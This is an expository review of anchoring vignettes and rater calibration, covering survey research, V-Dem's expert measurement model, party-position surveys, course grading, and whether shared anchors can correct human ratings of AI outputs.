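Vignettes can also show whether a correction is needed. Lin and Lee (2023), in *Anchoring Vignettes as a Diagnostic Tool for Cross-National (in)Comparability of Survey Measures*, asked about 18,000 people in nine European countries to place themselves and three hypothetical parties on an eleven-point left-right scale. The vignettes described each party's policies on economic regulation, redistribution, the size of government and cultural diversity.

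Lin and Lee divide the variation in the party ratings into three parts. V is the average difference between the vignettes, C is the average difference between countries, and I is the extent to which countries differ more on some vignettes than on others. Their measure of incomparability is

R = (C + I) / (V + C + I)

If people in every country rated the parties in the same way on average, R would be 0. It was 0.112 for the left–right scale, compared with 0.903 for King's data on political efficacy in China and Mexico. The vignettes may explain part of this difference, because R falls when they describe more widely spaced levels of a trait, and King's vignettes described people with very similar levels of influence.

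R also leaves out differences between people in the same country, so a low R doesn't mean that those people use the scale alike. In an example from Lin and Lee's appendix, individual differences make up 90% of all variation, vignettes 5%, and the two country terms the other 5%. R is 0.5, and would be the same if the individual differences were ten times larger or absent.

As the low figure would suggest, correcting the self-placements changed little. Eight of the nine countries moved by no more than three places in the ranking, but Poland fell from second furthest right to sixth or seventh, depending on how the researchers handled ties. Polish respondents were also the least likely to put the parties in the intended order. Lin and Lee note that left-wing parties in post-communist countries often lean towards conservative economic policies. If Poles understood "left" differently when they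 read the vignettes, vignette equivalence fails, and Poland's corrected position could be less accurate than its original one. Two Eurobarometer surveys from around the same time put Poland furthest right, but they also used uncorrected self-placements, so they cannot show which position is more accurate.

People within a culturally homogeneous population also use response scales differently. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* (2016) used vignettes in three nationally representative surveys of Qatari citizens, on economic well-being and political efficacy. Age, sex, education and social class all affected how people used the scale, and ignoring this changed the substantive conclusions. Benjamin and colleagues likewise found that differences in scale use within demographic groups were large compared with those between them. The Qatari results are good evidence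 that one correction per country is too crude. They don't show that the corrected answers are closer to the truth, because the study compared two statistical models and didn't check the answers against an independent measure such as respondents' bank balances.

Personality research has the same difficulty, because no test measures conscientiousness as directly as an eye chart measures vision. *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries* used people's ratings of 30 hypothetical characters to estimate how often people in each country chose the ends or the middle of the scale. Correcting for these habits changed the countries' ranking on conscientiousness and how well the ranking predicted outside criteria.

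### Where correction helped and where it did not

Correction has worked best for physical qualities, where people can describe a level concretely and researchers can measure it directly. Even there, the evidence covers only differences between groups and relationships across a whole sample.

Elsewhere, the effect of correction depends partly on which part of the scale people use. In Benjamin and colleagues' survey, demographic groups used the scale similarly around 70 out of 100, close to the average answer for life satisfaction, but differently around 55, close to the average for freedom from anxiety. Correction therefore barely changed how life satisfaction varied with age, income and other characteristics, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. Commenting on the paper, Kaiser (2026) calls the effects on such results modest overall and says this would be good news for well-being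 research if it holds more widely. Correction matters much more for studies of inequality in well-being, because the variance of the raw answers was more than twice that of the corrected estimates.

Clear evidence that correction makes answers less accurate is harder to find, since showing it also requires an independent measurement. The closest example is the English mobility study's comparison of ethnic groups, which is based on very few people. The corrections to Poland's left–right position and the PISA rankings may also have reduced accuracy. In both, many people failed to put the vignettes in the intended order, and the places where this happened most were among those whose rankings changed most. When misordering is common, a large correction is a reason to examine the vignettes before trusting the new ranking.

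## What happens when experts and graders rate outside cases with shared anchors?

In most of the surveys described so far, people rated themselves, and the vignettes described strangers. Political scientists have also given vignettes to experts who rate countries and political parties, and university teachers have a similar problem when several people grade one course. These raters are more like people who rate AI outputs because they don't rate themselves, so a vignette is just another case that all of them have rated.

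This makes response consistency easier to believe, because experts who rate a country aren't describing their own lives. The assumption can still fail, for example if experts judge a country they know well more strictly than an imaginary one.

### How V-Dem models its experts

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, measures democracy around the world with help from more than 4,200 country experts. One of its questions asks how free a country was from political killings in a given year, on a scale from 0 (killings are systematic) to 4 (there are none). About five experts independently rate each country and year. The scale describes each category in words, but one expert may say a government "somewhat" respects this freedom when another would say the same government "mostly" respects it.

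Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, describe how the project combines these ratings. Their model resembles King's threshold model, but it estimates separate thresholds for each expert instead of predicting them from characteristics such as age and education. It also estimates each expert's reliability. If a country's actual level is z, the probability that expert r gives it rating k is

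Φ((τᵣ,ₖ − z) / σᵣ) − Φ((τᵣ,ₖ₋₁ − z) / σᵣ)

where τᵣ,ₖ is the expert's threshold at the top of category k, and σᵣ is the typical size of the expert's errors. Suppose a country is half a unit above one of the thresholds. An expert whose errors are typically 0.5 units will put it above that threshold 84% of the time. An expert whose errors are typically 2 units will do so only 60% of the time, so this expert's ratings tell the researchers much less.

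The model therefore estimates a country's level as a weighted average of a starting estimate, which has a weight of 1, and the level each expert seems to have perceived, which has a weight of 1/σᵣ. If five experts each have a weight of 1, the starting estimate contributes a sixth of the result.

Five experts per country is too few to estimate each expert's thresholds separately, so the model pulls the estimates towards averages. It assumes that each expert's thresholds are close to the average for experts on the same country, and that this average is close to the world average. An expert's estimated thresholds stay near the country average unless their ratings contain enough information to move them further away. Pemstein and colleagues chose the strength of this pull after experiments and discussion, and call the choice "somewhat arbitrary". They describe it as a compromise between letting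 experts differ by any amount in how they use the scale and assuming, as most expert surveys do, that they don't differ at all.

V-Dem treats any stretch of years in which no expert changes their rating as a single observation, because its software lets an expert apply one score to many years by clicking and dragging. If five experts each gave a northern European country the top score for every year since World War II, counting each year as a separate agreement would greatly exaggerate their reliability.

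### Experts who share no cases

Experts on the same country usually rate the same years, often more than a century, so the model can easily estimate who is stricter. Comparing experts on different countries is much harder because most of them rate only one country. If everyone who rates Denmark were stricter than everyone who rates Canada, the ratings would look the same as if Denmark really were less free. King and colleagues faced the same problem with self-ratings.

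One solution is bridging, which links raters who judged different cases through cases that some of them have in common. Suppose an expert rates both Canada and Denmark, and is one category stricter than the other Canada experts but agrees with the other Denmark experts. If the expert uses the same thresholds for both countries, the Denmark experts are about one category stricter than the Canada experts. V-Dem (2018) explains that a single bridging expert therefore provides information about colleagues who rated only one of the two countries.

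V-Dem asks some experts to rate a second country over a long period and others to rate several countries for one year, usually 2012. But most experts know only a few countries well, and many don't feel comfortable rating any country but their own. Some experts who rated a country for only one year also saw it very differently from its regular experts, so its score jumped in that year. V-Dem now uses these extra ratings only to compare experts' thresholds and leaves them out of the country's published score.

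If there are too few links, the model relies on its starting estimate. V-Dem first tried the usual choice of starting every country at the middle of the scale, but this pulled down countries that nearly always received top ratings. For example, the Netherlands' estimate for freedom from political killings fell in 2013–14, the only period for which every expert gave the country a perfect score. V-Dem now starts from the average of the raw ratings, weighted by how confident the experts said they were. This avoids the problem with the Netherlands, but poorly linked countries keep whatever bias the raw ratings contain. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't correct differences in scale use where links are sparse.

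### Vignettes that every expert can rate

Because V-Dem could not get enough bridging from real countries, it has included anchoring vignettes in every survey round since 2016. Each vignette describes an imaginary country without naming a place or a year, so experts can rate it whatever country they specialise in. The model treats vignettes almost like any other case, except that many more experts have rated them. It gives each vignette one latent level for all experts, so the method still depends on vignette equivalence.

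Vignettes also cover parts of the scale that experts may never use otherwise. An expert who rates only Canada may never need the lowest categories for political killings, so their ratings contain almost no information about their lower thresholds. V-Dem's researchers tried to write vignettes that fall near the boundaries between categories, where a small difference in thresholds changes the rating. They also give the model a rough starting estimate of each vignette's level, based on the boundary it was written for, and the experts' ratings can shift that estimate.

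Vignettes are optional for most V-Dem experts, and the response rate among returning experts has often been close to 80%. Some of the original experts left before the vignettes existed, so V-Dem can no longer collect their answers. The project was too large to test several versions of every vignette in advance. Instead, the researchers check after each round whether experts put the vignettes in a consistent order, and write new ones for questions where the order is inconsistent. In 2018 they replaced around 20% of the worst-performing vignettes.

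Vignettes don't fully correct for differences in experts' reference points. V-Dem has separate experts for the years before 1900, who also rate 1900 to 1920 for comparison with the regular experts. Many of them gave the same countries and years higher scores than the regular experts did. Pemstein and colleagues think this is because most countries were less democratic in the nineteenth century, so a country in 1910 looks good to someone who has just rated 1810. These historical experts had to complete vignettes, and about a third also rated other countries, but the model still had too little information to correct the difference by itself. V-Dem therefore adjusts the starting estimates by the average gap between the two groups in the years they share.

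New experts who rated only the years from 2005 onwards may have had a similar problem. V-Dem now also asks recruits to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000, so that they have the whole period in mind. Recruits who did this gave scores closer to those of the long-standing experts than earlier recruits did. Rating the extra years seems to have changed how people used the scale, which reduced the need for a correction afterwards. People who rate AI outputs might also change their standards as models improve, so raters who joined at different times could disagree for the same reason.

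V-Dem also uses its estimates to check experts' new ratings. It predicts an expert's new rating from that expert's earlier thresholds and reliability and from the other experts' new scores, then looks for large differences between the predicted and actual ratings. An expert whose rating differs greatly from the prediction could have been careless, changed standards, or known something the other experts didn't.

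### When the models beat a simple average

V-Dem cannot check its corrected scores against independent measurements, because none exist for most of the qualities it studies. In *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data*, Marquardt and Pemstein (2018) therefore tested item response theory (IRT) models, the family V-Dem's model belongs to, on simulated ratings, where they knew the right answers.

An earlier version, *IRT models for expert-coded panel data* (2017), describes the simulations in detail. The researchers treated the average expert rating of political killings for each country and year as the truth. They then generated new ratings, varying how much experts differed in their thresholds and reliability. Each simulated expert rated the same countries and years as a real V-Dem expert, so the simulated data had as few links between countries as the real data.

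When experts differed in scale use and reliability, models that allowed for both came closer to the truth than simple averages. When there were no such differences, the models did about as well as the average. Modeling scale use by estimating every threshold separately for each expert worked better when differences between experts were smaller. When they were large, assuming that an expert's thresholds all move up or down together worked better, probably because this simpler model has fewer quantities to estimate from sparse data.

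A simulation can favour a model if it generates data in the way the model assumes. To address this, Marquardt and Pemstein generated ratings under several different assumptions in *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys* (2021). According to the working-paper version, averages and models again performed similarly when experts varied little, and the models performed better when experts varied a lot. The simulations do not show how much V-Dem's real experts vary, or how much the vignettes improve the real scores.

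In the real data on political killings, six versions of the model gave similar results, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. That may mean the experts didn't differ much, but Marquardt and Pemstein point out that there may have been too few links between countries for any version to detect the differences.

The ratings of Russia show why researchers might want more than an average. The experts disagreed so much that most periods were hard to tell apart using the average and its margin of error. Yet all but one thought killings were more systematic under Stalin than under the tsars or in the late Soviet Union. The remaining expert rated the Stalin years as the freest. The models gave this person little weight and produced much more precise estimates.

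It's less clear how to treat one expert's ratings of Canada. This expert thought that political killings happened there occasionally until the 1960s, while all the others thought there had been none since 1900. The expert may have made a mistake, or may have counted deaths that the others overlooked or did not consider political. The model assumes that experts are right on average once it accounts for their thresholds, so it tends to treat unusual patterns of ratings as unreliable. Marquardt and Pemstein warn that it may treat a systematic difference as random error, and that experts who share the same mistake will look reliable.

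In AI feedback, a rater with unusual values can look unreliable. A company could use anchors to correct for differences in raters' thresholds without giving less weight to raters who disagree with the majority. V-Dem's model does both, which makes more sense for a factual question about killings than for a question about which AI answers are offensive.

### Placing political parties

Experts on political parties have the same problem as V-Dem's experts. In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, political scientists place parties from their own country on scales such as economic left to right. The 2010 survey included vignettes about imaginary parties. Bakker, Jolly and colleagues used these vignettes in *The European Common Space* to put parties from across the European Union on a common scale. Using the same survey, *Anchoring the Experts* found only limited evidence that experts in different countries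 placed parties differently on the economic scale.

de la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *A Global Scale of Economic Left–Right Party Positions*, extended this work to Latin America, North America, Australia and Israel. They had ratings of 434 parties in 48 countries, on a scale from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right), and three vignettes. The left-wing party wants steeply progressive taxes and a strong role for government. The centre party supports "welfare policies within a market economy", with investment in education and health. The right-wing party wants small government, privatisation and low taxes.

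Of the 682 experts who answered the vignette questions, all but eight (about 1%) put these parties in the intended order. Misordering was far more common in the survey of political freedom that Wand, King and Lau analysed, but the comparison is rough because that survey had six vignettes instead of three, and some were close together. Still, it suggests that knowledgeable raters and widely spaced vignettes can avoid much of the confusion seen in general surveys.

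De la Cerda and colleagues used the same kind of model as Benjamin and colleagues, with a shift and a stretch for each expert. The shift shows whether an expert tends to place parties too far left or right, and the stretch shows whether they exaggerate or understate the distances between parties. The researchers chose a version that does not pull experts towards a common average, because they wanted any differences in scale use to show as fully as possible.

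The differences were small. De la Cerda and colleagues report that, on average, North American experts placed parties 0.14 units too far left and Latin American experts placed them 0.09 units too far right, about 17% and 11% of the standard deviation of the parties' positions. Israeli experts exaggerated the distances between parties most, with a stretch of 1.17 (1 means no distortion). Raw and corrected positions had a correlation of 0.992, which still leaves a typical discrepancy of about an eighth of the standard deviation, enough to change the order of two similar parties. The discrepancies were larger between regions than within them, so the correction matters most for comparisons across regions, such as whether the British Conservatives are to the right of the American Republicans.

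One of the vignettes may have caused part of the difference. North American experts placed the centre party considerably further left than experts elsewhere did, the most striking gap between regions. If they tended to place everything further left, all three vignettes should have shifted by similar amounts. Support for welfare policies may sound more left-wing to an American than to a European, and if so, vignette equivalence fails for this party. The model would then adjust for some of the difference in meaning as if it were a difference in scale use, and move real American parties too far right.

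To link ratings from Europe and the United States, Struthers, Hare and Bakker (2019), in *Bridging the pond*, asked scholars who live in the United States but study politics elsewhere to place both American parties and parties in the country they specialise in. They compared this approach with vignettes and were optimistic that these scholars could provide the link. Real parties have an advantage over imaginary ones because experts don't have to guess at details that a three-sentence description leaves out. But the approach needs people who know both party systems, and they may not use the scale in the same way as colleagues who know only one.

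How well shared anchors work also depends on what is being rated. In *Analyzing the Cross-National Comparability of Party Positions*, Bakker, Jolly and Polk point out that social and cultural positions are more complicated to compare than economic ones because different issues are central in different countries. As a result, no single imaginary party can represent the same position everywhere. Harmfulness may be more like social and cultural positions than economic ones, since it covers many kinds of harm and raters may disagree about which matter most.

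### Several graders in one course

Bridging is much easier when every rater can judge every case. In *Bridging the Grade Gap*, Kates, Paulsen and colleagues (2023) tested bridging in an introductory politics course with 140 students and three teaching assistants. Each assistant would normally grade only some of the students, but for this study all three graded everyone's midterm exam. The researchers could then compare the grade a student would normally have received with the average of all three.

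The assistants had followed good practice by training on a common set of criteria, discussing how to grade sample answers, and grading without knowing whose exams they were reading. Even so, when each student's grade came from only one assistant, the student's rank differed from the rank based on all three grades by an average of 22.5 places out of 135. That could change a student's letter grade in a course that grades by rank.

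The researchers then kept all three grades for a few randomly chosen exams and only one grade for each of the rest. They fitted a model with a shift and a stretch for each grader, like the one for political parties, and repeated this 100 times for each number of shared exams. A single shared exam halved the error in the large majority of cases. Each additional shared exam helped less, but using more of them reduced the risk of relying on an unhelpful one. A handful of shared exams removed more than half of the error for less than 10% more grading. For example, six shared exams would add twelve gradings to the original 135, an increase of about 9%.

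This small number of shared exams was enough because the main problem was that one assistant was consistently stricter than the other two but ranked the students in nearly the same order. If a strict grader gives an exam 70 and another gives it 78, adding 8 points to all the strict grader's exams removes most of the unfairness. It did not matter whether the shared exams were good, average or poor, because a constant difference in strictness appears in all of them.

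The difference between two graders on one exam may also be due to chance, and the correction would then carry that error into the grade of every student the grader marked. If each grade has a random error of about 5 points, the difference between two graders on a single exam has an error of about 7 points. With eight shared exams, the error in the average difference falls to 2.5. The model in the study also used the grades of students with only one grader. Each assistant's group was large enough to show roughly where a typical student stood, which helps explain why one shared exam worked so well. Five ratings of AI outputs from one person are too few to show where a typical output stands.

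The average of three graders isn't necessarily the right grade, so the classroom results show only that bridging brings one grader's ranking closer to that of the whole group. Kates and colleagues also simulated 27 sets of grades for which they knew the students' true ability. Their method did better than ordinary grading in all but the one where graders agreed perfectly. The benefit grew with the number of graders, the number of students and the differences between graders. In nine further simulations, a model with separate thresholds like V-Dem's was slightly better when graders differed a lot, but both models were far better than no bridging.

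This result is the most encouraging one for AI feedback because the shared exams were ordinary student work. Most raters can judge most AI outputs in a language they know, so a company could likewise use real outputs as anchors instead of inventing them. Comparing raters who work in different languages, as Scale AI's and Translated's raters did for HelpSteer3-Preference, would be closer to V-Dem's problem.

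But Kates and colleagues assume that graders are consistent and broadly agree on what makes an answer good. This was true of the three teaching assistants, but not of the three people who rated emoji summaries of Bangla sentences. Most of the disagreement among those three raters would have remained even with shared anchors.

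## Do the assumptions hold when people rate AI outputs?

Nobody appears to have published a test of either assumption with anchors in AI feedback. But studies of how people handle test questions, long labelling jobs and judgements of harm suggest that response consistency is the easier assumption to meet.

Response consistency, the assumption that raters use the scale the same way for anchors as for everything else they rate, is more likely to hold here than in health surveys, where people may excuse in themselves what they would call a problem in a stranger. An anchor is a prompt and an output like any other, and the rater has no personal stake in it. As long as raters can't tell which outputs are anchors, they can't treat them differently.

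### Raters who recognise the anchors

Companies already mix gold questions, which have known answers, into labelling work, and may stop workers who get too many wrong from continuing. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, explain that workers normally can't distinguish gold questions from ordinary ones. But if the pool is small, the same questions keep coming up and workers flag them. Workers can also collude, according to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025). For *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), a study of crowd workers, researchers wrote 11,290 different test questions so that nobody could memorise them. That solution wouldn't work for anchors, which link raters only if many of them judge the same outputs.

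People work differently when they know they are being tested. In experiments by Hettiachchi and colleagues, workers drew boxes around faces in photographs. Openly marked gold questions, combined with feedback, warnings and bonuses, made the boxes 7.5% more accurate than having no such questions. The workers took more care over the whole job, which would not be a problem for anchors. It would be a problem if raters changed their behaviour only for the anchors. A strict rater might recognise an anchor, guess that the company expects a 3 and give it a 3, but give an ordinary output at the same level a 5. The correction would then miss the rater's strictness and leave all the strict scores unchanged.

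Layout can cause a similar mismatch. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first, and 39.3% when it came second. Raters could therefore rate the same output differently when it appears as an anchor on a separate screen at the start of a job than when it appears in the normal queue.

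### Standards that drift

Anchors show which thresholds a rater used at the time. If the job lasts for weeks, the thresholds may have moved by the end.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used hidden repeats to check whether raters were consistent. Two people labelled examples of antithesis in research papers, including whether they found them annoying, and 80 of the examples appeared twice. One person gave 61 of them the same label both times, and the other gave 67 the same label. The second person called 5.6% of recent examples annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the next, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. If the change came from the rater, anchors from the first day would have given the wrong threshold for the second day.

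Tired raters are a different problem, because fatigue mostly adds random error. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), people who sorted images into ten categories were 94.9% accurate on average, but accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session for 18 of them. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. The average length of their runs of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, most clearly for two of them. Agreement fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became common. A rater who has stopped paying attention gives an anchor whatever label the last few outputs got, so that rating contains little information about the rater's thresholds.

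Neighbouring items can shift a rating as well. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they gave the next ones lower subjectivity scores. Anchors could have the same effect. A company that wants its anchors to cover the whole scale will include some very harmful outputs, and the outputs rated just after those may look mild.

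Over longer periods, raters may see fewer harmful outputs as models become safer. Earlier research reviewed in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* suggests that this could move their thresholds in either direction. People who search for something rare usually become more reluctant to report it, but in some experiments they became more willing to report doubtful cases. The direction seems to depend partly on whether they get feedback after each answer.

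Drift is not inevitable. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* sets out to explain why crowd workers stay so consistent, and most of the hidden repeats in the antithesis study got the same label again. A company can also detect drift fairly easily by showing a rater the same anchor again.

### Anchors on other topics

People rate things relative to others of the same kind. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse* (2026) reports nine experiments on moral judgement in which people seemed to rate a humiliating prank as at least as immoral as a war crime involving murder. The paper compares this to calling a dog "big", which may be true among house pets but false among mammals. The result disappeared when people judged each act against an explicit moral benchmark.

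This is encouraging for anchors, since a shared benchmark solved the problem, but it also suggests that anchors on one subject may not suit ratings on another. A rater might give a dangerous diet tip a 5 for harm because it is bad for diet advice, and a vague remark about explosives a 3 because it is mild for that subject. On a common scale of harm, this rater has lower thresholds for diet advice than for weapons, so anchors about weapons would give the wrong correction for the diet tips.

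In Benjamin and colleagues' well-being survey, much of how people used the rating scale carried over from one topic to another, but no comparable estimate exists for ratings of AI outputs.

### What raters see in an anchor

Hiding the anchors and spreading them through the job would not help satisfy vignette equivalence, because raters could still see different levels of harm or helpfulness in the same anchor.

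*Activating the Annotator* (2026) shows how easily perceptions of harm can change. Two groups rated the same 30 items, and the researchers encouraged one group to draw on their lived experience. The 60 people in that group gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 for the 44 people in the other group. If the items had been used as anchors, the correction would have treated the first group as about a third of a point stricter. But the groups also differed in whom they thought the texts targeted, so at least some people were reading the texts differently. Their thresholds may have shifted too, and we can't tell from the averages how much of the gap came from each.

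Raters may also see the same things in an output and weigh them differently. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. Raters may disagree about whether it matters most that the answer is accurate about the possible causes, refers the user to a doctor or avoids causing alarm. A reply that lists depression, diabetes and a brain tumour as possible causes will look harmful to someone who cares most about avoiding alarm.

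To find out how common such conflicts are, Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o judge pairs of outputs from two well-known collections of safety preferences, deciding which output better followed each of 21 principles for chatbots. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, they all favored the same output or none of them applied. But even when the principles agreed, the human raters chose the other output in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's collection and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, which makes the low rate of conflict less promising for anchors. Some raters may have chosen carelessly or followed a principle missing from the list, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs.

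Raters may also understand the question differently. If the anchor is a warm reply with little information, a rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative would score it low and look strict. The correction would then raise all of that rater's scores, including those for dry, factual answers the rater already liked. Much the same would happen to a rater who wants practical steps, while one who takes "helpful" to mean kind would look lenient.

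### Four kinds of anchor

The chance of meeting vignette equivalence depends on what the anchor is meant to show.

**Factual errors** can be judged against a right answer, but only if raters know it. Evidence on this comes from AI judges. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), language models scored answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers used known correct and incorrect answers to anchor the ends of the scale. Without an answer key, the judges gave correct answers an average of 3.91 and incorrect ones 2.32, a gap of 1.59 points. With the key, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, a gap of 3.30 points.

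Raters who miss an error in an anchor would presumably score that anchor too generously. The correction would then treat them as lenient and lower all their scores, even for answers they had judged correctly. Giving raters an answer key fixes this for the anchors. But if they have no key for ordinary outputs, they will perceive those less accurately and perhaps score them more cautiously, which could violate response consistency.

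Instruction-following is probably the most suitable quality for anchors. If a user asks for three sentences and the output has five, all raters who count the sentences will see the same violation. Buyl and colleagues argue that judging an output against one specific principle can be far more objective than judging which output is "better" or "safer". Raters may still disagree about how much two extra sentences matter, but that is a smaller disagreement than one about whether the output broke the instruction.

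**Offensiveness** has no comparable standard. If a model quotes the offensive words in a popular song, for example, people who hear those words every day may perceive less offence than people who have only heard them as insults, and neither group has misread the output.

The assumptions are even harder to meet for **political neutrality**. Even one person's judgment of neutrality can change. In Ghafouri and colleagues' data, the rater who judged the reply about Kanye West twice gave it 87 one time and 54 the other. Different raters may not even agree on the order of the anchors. If one output leans left and another leans right, people on each side may see the other side's output as more biased, which leaves no agreed order for the recoding to use.

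The safest anchors are therefore the least like the judgements that most need attention. A company could use outputs with extra sentences or missed formatting requests as anchors to correct ratings of harm. Vignette equivalence would be reasonably safe, but response consistency would depend on raters using a scale for harm in the same way as one for following instructions. If the company used harmful outputs as anchors instead, it would keep response consistency but have to assume that all raters see the same harm in them.

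### When values look like strictness

Using harmful outputs as anchors creates a problem that more data cannot solve. Suppose rater r sees every output as more harmful than other people do, by an amount dᵣ. Output j has level θⱼ on a common scale, so this rater perceives

θⱼ + dᵣ + error

and gives the output a rating above category k if

θⱼ + dᵣ + error > τᵣₖ

where τᵣₖ is the rater's threshold at the top of category k. Subtracting dᵣ from both sides gives

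θⱼ + error > τᵣₖ − dᵣ

The ratings therefore depend only on the difference τᵣₖ − dᵣ. Raising dᵣ by 10 has the same effect as lowering all the rater's thresholds by 10. This is true of every output, whether it is an anchor or not, so rating more outputs doesn't help distinguish the two changes.

In the following example, rater B sets lower thresholds for the labels than rater A does. Rater C uses the same thresholds as A but sees every output as 10 points more harmful.

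| Rater | Thresholds | Extra harm perceived (d) | Output at 15 | Output at 35 | Output at 55 | Output at 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 10, 30, 50, 70 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Raters B and C give identical ratings. If A, B and C also judge a set of anchors, B and C will rate the anchors more severely than A, and the correction will adjust both raters' scores by 10 points. This removes a difference in how A and B use numbers, but it also removes C's opinion that these outputs are worse than A thinks.

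The same thing happens if a rater sees larger differences between outputs than other people do. Someone who perceives twice the distance between a mild and a severe output, and whose thresholds and random errors are also twice as large, gives the same ratings as everyone else. A uniform d has no effect when raters choose which of two outputs is more harmful, because it applies to both and cancels out. It does affect numerical scores, and it matters most for safe/unsafe labels, where it can determine whether an output counts as acceptable.

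Self-ratings don't have this problem to the same degree, because a person's own level affects only the self-rating. Someone in more pain than other people rates their own pain higher, but doesn't rate a vignette about somebody else's pain any differently. The vignettes can therefore reveal the person's thresholds, and correcting for those thresholds preserves the real difference between people. With AI outputs, a difference in values affects the anchors as much as the outputs to be corrected. Survey researchers also can't tell a uniform difference in perception from a difference in thresholds, but in surveys this adds error to the corrected self-ratings. In AI feedback, it makes the corrected ratings look cleaner, because the raters now seem to agree.

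### Are uniform differences in harm ratings really about values?

Psychologists have evidence that people's general tendency to give high harm ratings reflects what they care about as well as how they use scales, so removing it could also remove real differences in their views. In *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, McGrath and Haslam (2020) asked people to rate, on a six-point scale, how far they agreed that each of 40 short stories was an example of bullying, prejudice, trauma or mental disorder. In one, a woman called Dolly clutches her purse without realising it when two African American men approach. Everyone rated the same stories, much as they would rate anchoring vignettes. McGrath and Haslam interpreted a person's average rating as the breadth of their concept of harm.

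Among 301 Americans, this average correlated at 0.44 with how much people's moral judgements depended on preventing harm, and at 0.40 with political liberalism. Its correlations with the moral questionnaire's sections on loyalty, authority and purity were all close to zero. This suggests that the first two correlations didn't come from a habit of agreeing with statements, which could have affected both measures because the questionnaire also used six-point scales. That habit should have produced correlations with the other three sections too.

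The researchers also asked questions such as whether chess is a sport and whether yeast is an animal, to find out whether some people define every category broadly. The correlations with moral views remained when they controlled for this tendency. In a later sample of 339 Australian students, the correlation with liberalism was much weaker, at 0.16.

A correlation of 0.44 means that the two measures share about a fifth of their variation, so people could also differ considerably in how they use the scale. But a correction that used these stories as anchors would remove the whole average, including the part that reflects moral concern. McGrath and Haslam describe one way that concepts of harm expand as a lowering of the threshold for identifying harm. In the survey question about who is elderly, the threshold only affects which word people use, because respondents' ages are the same whatever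 anyone calls them. With prejudice, the threshold may be what people actually disagree about.

### Disagreement about a single topic

Some disagreement remains after the correction because it affects only certain topics. In the three samples, correlations between people's average ratings for any two of the four concepts ranged from 0.23 to 0.50. Someone with a broad concept of bullying may therefore have a fairly narrow concept of mental disorder. The differences between Mishra and colleagues' groups of raters also depended on whether the images were sexual or violent.

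How much survives depends on the anchors. Take a rater who sees outputs that invade privacy as 20 points more harmful than other raters do, has no unusual views about violence and uses ordinary thresholds throughout. If the correction estimates one shift for all topics, the rater's remaining difference from the others will be:

| Topic of the anchors | Difference on privacy | Difference on violence |
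|---|---|---|
| Violence only | +20 | 0 |
| Privacy only | 0 | −20 |
| Half on each | +10 | −10 |

The correction fully preserves the rater's view about privacy if the anchors are about violence. If the anchors are about privacy, it erases that view and makes the rater seem far too lenient about violence. With anchors about both topics, half of the disagreement about privacy remains, and a false disagreement about violence appears. The 20-point gap between the topics remains in every case, but the company's choice of anchors determines whether it appears as a disagreement about privacy, violence or both. Correcting each topic separately would avoid the false disagreement about violence, but it would also remove the real one about privacy.

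### What are the raters for?

Whether removing such differences is acceptable depends on why a company asks people for ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, give evidence about something, or have some authority of their own over how the system should behave. Coyne doesn't discuss anchoring vignettes, but the framework applies to them.

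Raters who **extend the designers' judgement** should answer as the designers would. Coyne classifies OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project this way because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened raters for agreement with them. In this role, a rater who sees 10 points more harm than the designers is mistaken, whatever the reason, and correcting the score helps as long as the correction uses the designers as its reference. If raters on average see 5 points more harm than the designers, adjusting everyone to the average rater leaves all the scores 5 points too high.

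When raters **give evidence** about something that doesn't depend on opinion, such as whether a medicine dose is correct, a uniform difference between them means that somebody is wrong. That isn't necessarily the unusual rater. A pharmacist who sees dangers that other raters miss will look too strict, and correcting the pharmacist's ratings towards the average would discard the best evidence available.

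Offensiveness is different because, in Coyne's view, the raters' task is to reveal what the community finds offensive. On that view, their disagreement is part of the answer. Suppose raters label an output offensive if they perceive its offensiveness as above 40, and 70% of them perceive it as 35 while 30% perceive it as 45. Then 30% will label it offensive. A correction that moves everyone to the average rater's perception would put the output at 38 for all of them, so nobody would label it offensive and the company would conclude that it bothers no one.

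Raters with **authority** resemble a small legislature. Coyne argues that a random and representative group could have this role for questions such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Their judgements count because of whom they represent, so adjusting a strict rater's scores amounts to changing a vote. Correcting only for scale use would be legitimate, because the vote would then count as the rater intended, but we can't tell from the ratings how much of a rater's strictness is scale use. It might help to word questions in terms of consequences. One of Coyne's examples asks whether the system should be unable to produce an output, which probably leaves less room for private interpretations than asking raters to score harm out of 5.

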